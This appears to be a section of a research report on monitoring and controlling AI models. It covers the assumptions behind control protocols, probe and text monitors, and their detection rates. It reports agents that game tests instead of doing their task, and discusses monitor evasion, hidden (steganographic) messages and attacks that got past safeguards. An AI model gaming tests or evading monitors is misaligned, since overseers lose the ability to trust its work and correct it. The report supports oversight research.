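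The size of the effect in leading models is less certain. OpenAI found that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some of its models during training, which puts more direct pressure on reasoning than penalizing answers does, but concluded that substantial effects on monitoring were unlikely. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

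### What control protocols assume

Control protocols use trusted checks to limit what an untrusted model can do. They are meant to prevent harm even if the model works against its safeguards. Many of them depend on some of the separations below.

| Assumed separation | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Bad behaviour leaves signs in the part that the monitor reads | Detection rates for monitors with access to different parts, on the same known cases |
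| The monitor and the watched model fail in different cases | Correlations between their errors |
| Training hasn't removed the signs from the watched part | Detection rates on the same tests before and after training |
| Blocking or removing a part ends its influence | Swap tests and other interventions after the removal |
| The model's input can't change the monitor's rules or records | A proof from the structure of the software |

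Only the last kind of evidence can cover untested inputs. The others are measurements, and their results may not carry over to a model that behaves badly on purpose. Alfano and colleagues tested Iris on misuse by people and left open the question of deliberate evasion by the model. Gorbett and colleagues measured errors on fixed claims, and they note that errors may correlate more when one model judges another's text. The steganographic gap addresses a related question, whether a monitor gets less from a message than its intended reader does.

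### The case for watching one part

Misattribution matters less if the operator only has to decide whether to stop a conversation, because the operator would stop the same conversation whether the alarm was on the word *noon* or on the instruction. The location matters when the operator wants to delete something, let harmless work continue, or establish who asked for what.

Leakage can also help detection. If attention spreads traces of a harmful request over many later positions, a probe has many chances to find them, and suppressing the signal at one position won't necessarily hide the request. This is partly why a probe without memory can detect over 90% of harmful conversations.

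A monitor with partial access can catch what a monitor of another part misses. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) examined agents that exploit flaws in a test instead of doing the task. Agents did this in 50% to 96% of runs across three leading open models and three benchmarks. Probes on the models' internal vectors caught cases that a language model reading their reasoning had missed. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses* (2026), probes ranked vulnerable code above its corrected version in 61% to 67% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's written verdict was right about both versions in only 1% to 13% of pairs. The probe and verdict figures measure different things, and when the best prompting method also produced a ranking, the probe beat it only narrowly.

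Probes aren't always the better choice. In *Detection Without Correction*, a model's confidence in its output detected errors about as well as a probe, or better, in every model above 410 million parameters. The probe's advantage was that it could raise an alarm before the model wrote anything. Alfano and colleagues found that language models reading the text judged isolated requests better than Iris did when few false alarms were allowed.

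Even an imperfect monitor can stop most attacks. When Alfano and colleagues replayed recorded attacks that had got past Beam's own safeguards, Iris reduced the share of all attempts that succeeded without an alarm from 8.27% to 0.56%. For 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, at least one successful attack still went unnoticed. The attacker received no feedback from the probe, so an attacker who could adapt to it might do better.
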